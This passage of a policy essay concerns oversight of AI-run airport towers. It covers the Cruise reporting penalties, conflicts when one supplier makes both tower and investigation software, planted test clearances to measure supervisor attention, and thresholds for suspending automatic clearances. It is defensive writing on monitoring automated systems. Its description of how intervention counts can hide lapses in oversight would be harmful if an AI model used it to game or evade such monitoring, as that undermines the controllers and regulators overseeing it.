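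The financial penalties came a year later and were small for a company owned mainly by General Motors. Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million and amended four crash reports to describe the automated system's role more fully. It also had to submit a plan for better reporting and meet the regulator every quarter for at least two years, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. In November 2024 it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Losing its permits probably hurt Cruise far more than paying $2 million, so a tower regulator should be able to suspend an approval for misleading reports, even if the software turns out to be safe.

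The case also shows why it matters who investigates. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm investigating for Cruise, interviewed 88 people and reviewed over 200,000 documents. It severely criticised Cruise's leaders but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. The finding and the charge do not flatly contradict each other, because the law firm concentrated on the meetings and the charge concerned the written report. Still, a regulator that had relied on the company's own investigation might have closed the case in January.

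### Using AI to investigate incidents

AI can help people work through large numbers of records. Controllers filed 172,518 mandatory reports about the Washington airport's airspace in eleven years, and only 90 concerned close calls between helicopters and airplanes. The FAA used an AI model to sort and summarise its safety reports for the NTSB, and the summary identified runway 33 as a recurring problem. The same summary in 2023 might have helped the controllers who wanted to move the route.

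American contract towers may soon use AI in this way. On 1 December 2026, Midwest Air Traffic Control Service, which runs more than 100 facilities in the United States and abroad, announced plans to adopt an AI model called ZEE. Staff would use it to search transcripts of radio calls, match them with surveillance data, investigate incidents and design training exercises (Ryan, 2026, *Contract Towers to Adopt AI Technology*). The companies have not given a timeline, and the plan leaves human controllers in charge of traffic.

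A transcript is a risky substitute for the recording. In the two minutes before the Washington collision, the controller and the aircraft on his frequencies made 29 transmissions. If each had a dozen words and the transcription software got 1% of them wrong, the transcript would contain three or four mistakes. One mistake in a runway number could reverse an investigation's conclusion, so a person should listen to the recording of any exchange that matters.

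The larger problem would arise if one supplier provided both the tower software and the software used to investigate accidents. For example, a student pilot reads back "crossing runway two seven", and the tower software wrongly transcribes it as "holding short of runway two seven". The software therefore doesn't correct the student, who taxis in front of a landing aircraft. If the investigators use the same speech model, it may make the same error when it transcribes the recording. The transcript would then show a correct readback, and the student would appear to have ignored it.

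ZEE's developer, Archer Aviation, makes electric air taxis. It designed the model for uses ranging from air taxis to airlines and air traffic management, according to eVTOL Insights' *Archer Unveils Zee, Aviation-Specific AI Foundation Model*. Unmanned Airspace reported that Archer's chief executive said whoever "owns the data and the foundation model" will help lead the industry. If one of Archer's air taxis were involved in an incident at a Midwest tower, the company's own software could help determine which radio calls investigators read first, though nothing suggests that Archer would distort an investigation.

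An approver can reduce the conflict by requiring the investigation software to come from a different supplier and use a different model. Two companies may license the same model under different names, so the approver has to ask which model each product uses. The official investigators should also be able to work from the raw recordings without either product.

### Why fewer interventions can be bad news

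A provider will probably report how often supervisors overrule the software, and present a falling number as progress. Suppose supervisors at the small airport in the earlier example stepped in 40 times in the first year and 20 times in the third, each time after the software had issued or proposed a clearance with too little margin. At least two explanations fit these figures.

| | First year | Third year, if the software improved | Third year, if attention declined |
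|---|---|---|---|
| Poor clearances | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Share that supervisors catch | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Interventions | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Poor clearances that nobody stops | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| Expected catches in 50 planted tests | 40 | 40 | 20 |

The number of interventions is the same in both versions of the third year, but supervisors miss six times as many poor clearances if their attention has declined. Planted tests can distinguish the two explanations because the provider knows how many errors it planted. If supervisors catch 41 of 50, their attention has held up, and their 20 real interventions imply about 24 poor clearances in the year. If they catch 21 of 50, the same 20 interventions imply about 48. Ten tests would be too few, since supervisors could easily score six whether or not their attention had declined.

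A simulator drill measures whether supervisors can recognise an error, but not whether they are paying attention during a routine shift. Some tests therefore have to take place at the live position. If the software displays each takeoff clearance a minute before transmitting it, the provider can insert a false one that has no connection to the radio. The supervisor either cancels it or lets it pass, and is told immediately that it was a test. Airport security similarly tests screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

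To avoid the loss of trust that Bainbridge warned of, the provider should tell supervisors that tests occur, run few of them, and have a second person watch the real traffic during each one. The tests must also resemble the software's real mistakes. If planted errors are more obvious than real ones, the catch rate will overstate how often supervisors catch real errors.

A second way to estimate how many poor clearances supervisors catch doesn't use false clearances. Each night, reviewers who don't know what the supervisors did examine the day's proposed clearances. Suppose that over a year the reviewers flag 30 poor ones, of which supervisors had caught 12. That suggests a catch rate of 40%, so if supervisors intervened 20 times that year, there were about 50 poor clearances in all. If the reviewers had flagged only 15, including the same 12, the catch rate would be 80% and the total 25.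 The method assumes that supervisors and reviewers don't tend to miss the same clearances. If they do, for example because fog hides the problem from both, the real total is higher.

The log of software changes can also help explain a fall in interventions. If they fall sharply after an update, the update may have worked. But if they drift down for a year with no update and similar traffic, the supervisors are the more likely cause, because unchanged software should not improve over time.

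### Thresholds that suspend the approval

The thresholds below are illustrative figures for the same airport. An approver would set the actual thresholds from its trials, before the provider had any reason to dispute a particular result.

| Measure | Opens a review | Suspends automatic clearances |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-margin events, in which a clearance leaves less time to recover than the approval requires | Six in a month, against a normal two | One landing clearance left standing for an occupied runway with the aircraft inside the last mile |
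| Interventions | A rise or fall of half within a year | None on this measure alone |
| Missed interventions, from the nightly review | More than 30% of poor clearances | More than 50% |
| Planted tests and drills | Fewer than 35 catches in 50 | Fewer than 30 in 50 |
| Manual hours | Any supervisor below the monthly minimum | Too few practised controllers to run the scheduled traffic |
| Software changes | Any change that affects clearances | Any unapproved version in service |
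| Recording | Any gap | A replay that fails to reproduce the day's clearances, until the provider explains why |

A threshold has to be low enough to catch a decline but high enough that chance seldom triggers it. If loss-of-margin events happen independently at an average of two a month, a threshold of six a month will be reached by chance in about one month in 60. If the average rises to six, that threshold has about a 55% chance of catching the rise in the first month and an 80% chance within two. A threshold of four would catch the rise sooner but would also trigger a needless review roughly every seven months, and people would soon stop taking the reviews seriously.

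The Washington alerts show why a program should count the events by a fixed definition and send the totals to the regulator and the provider at the same time. Reviewers could attach an explanation to an event but not remove it from the count. The definition must also cover the last few hundred feet above the runway, where TCAS orders are missing from the record.

The provider's duty manager should have to suspend the software as soon as it crosses a threshold, without waiting for approval from the regulator or an executive. California's order to Cruise is a useful model because it stopped the company from running cars without a driver but let it keep its permit to test them with one. A suspended tower could similarly keep its cameras, warnings and proposed clearances while controllers issued every instruction themselves. Before automatic clearances resume, the regulator should require the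 provider to find the cause, correct it and repeat the tests the tower failed.
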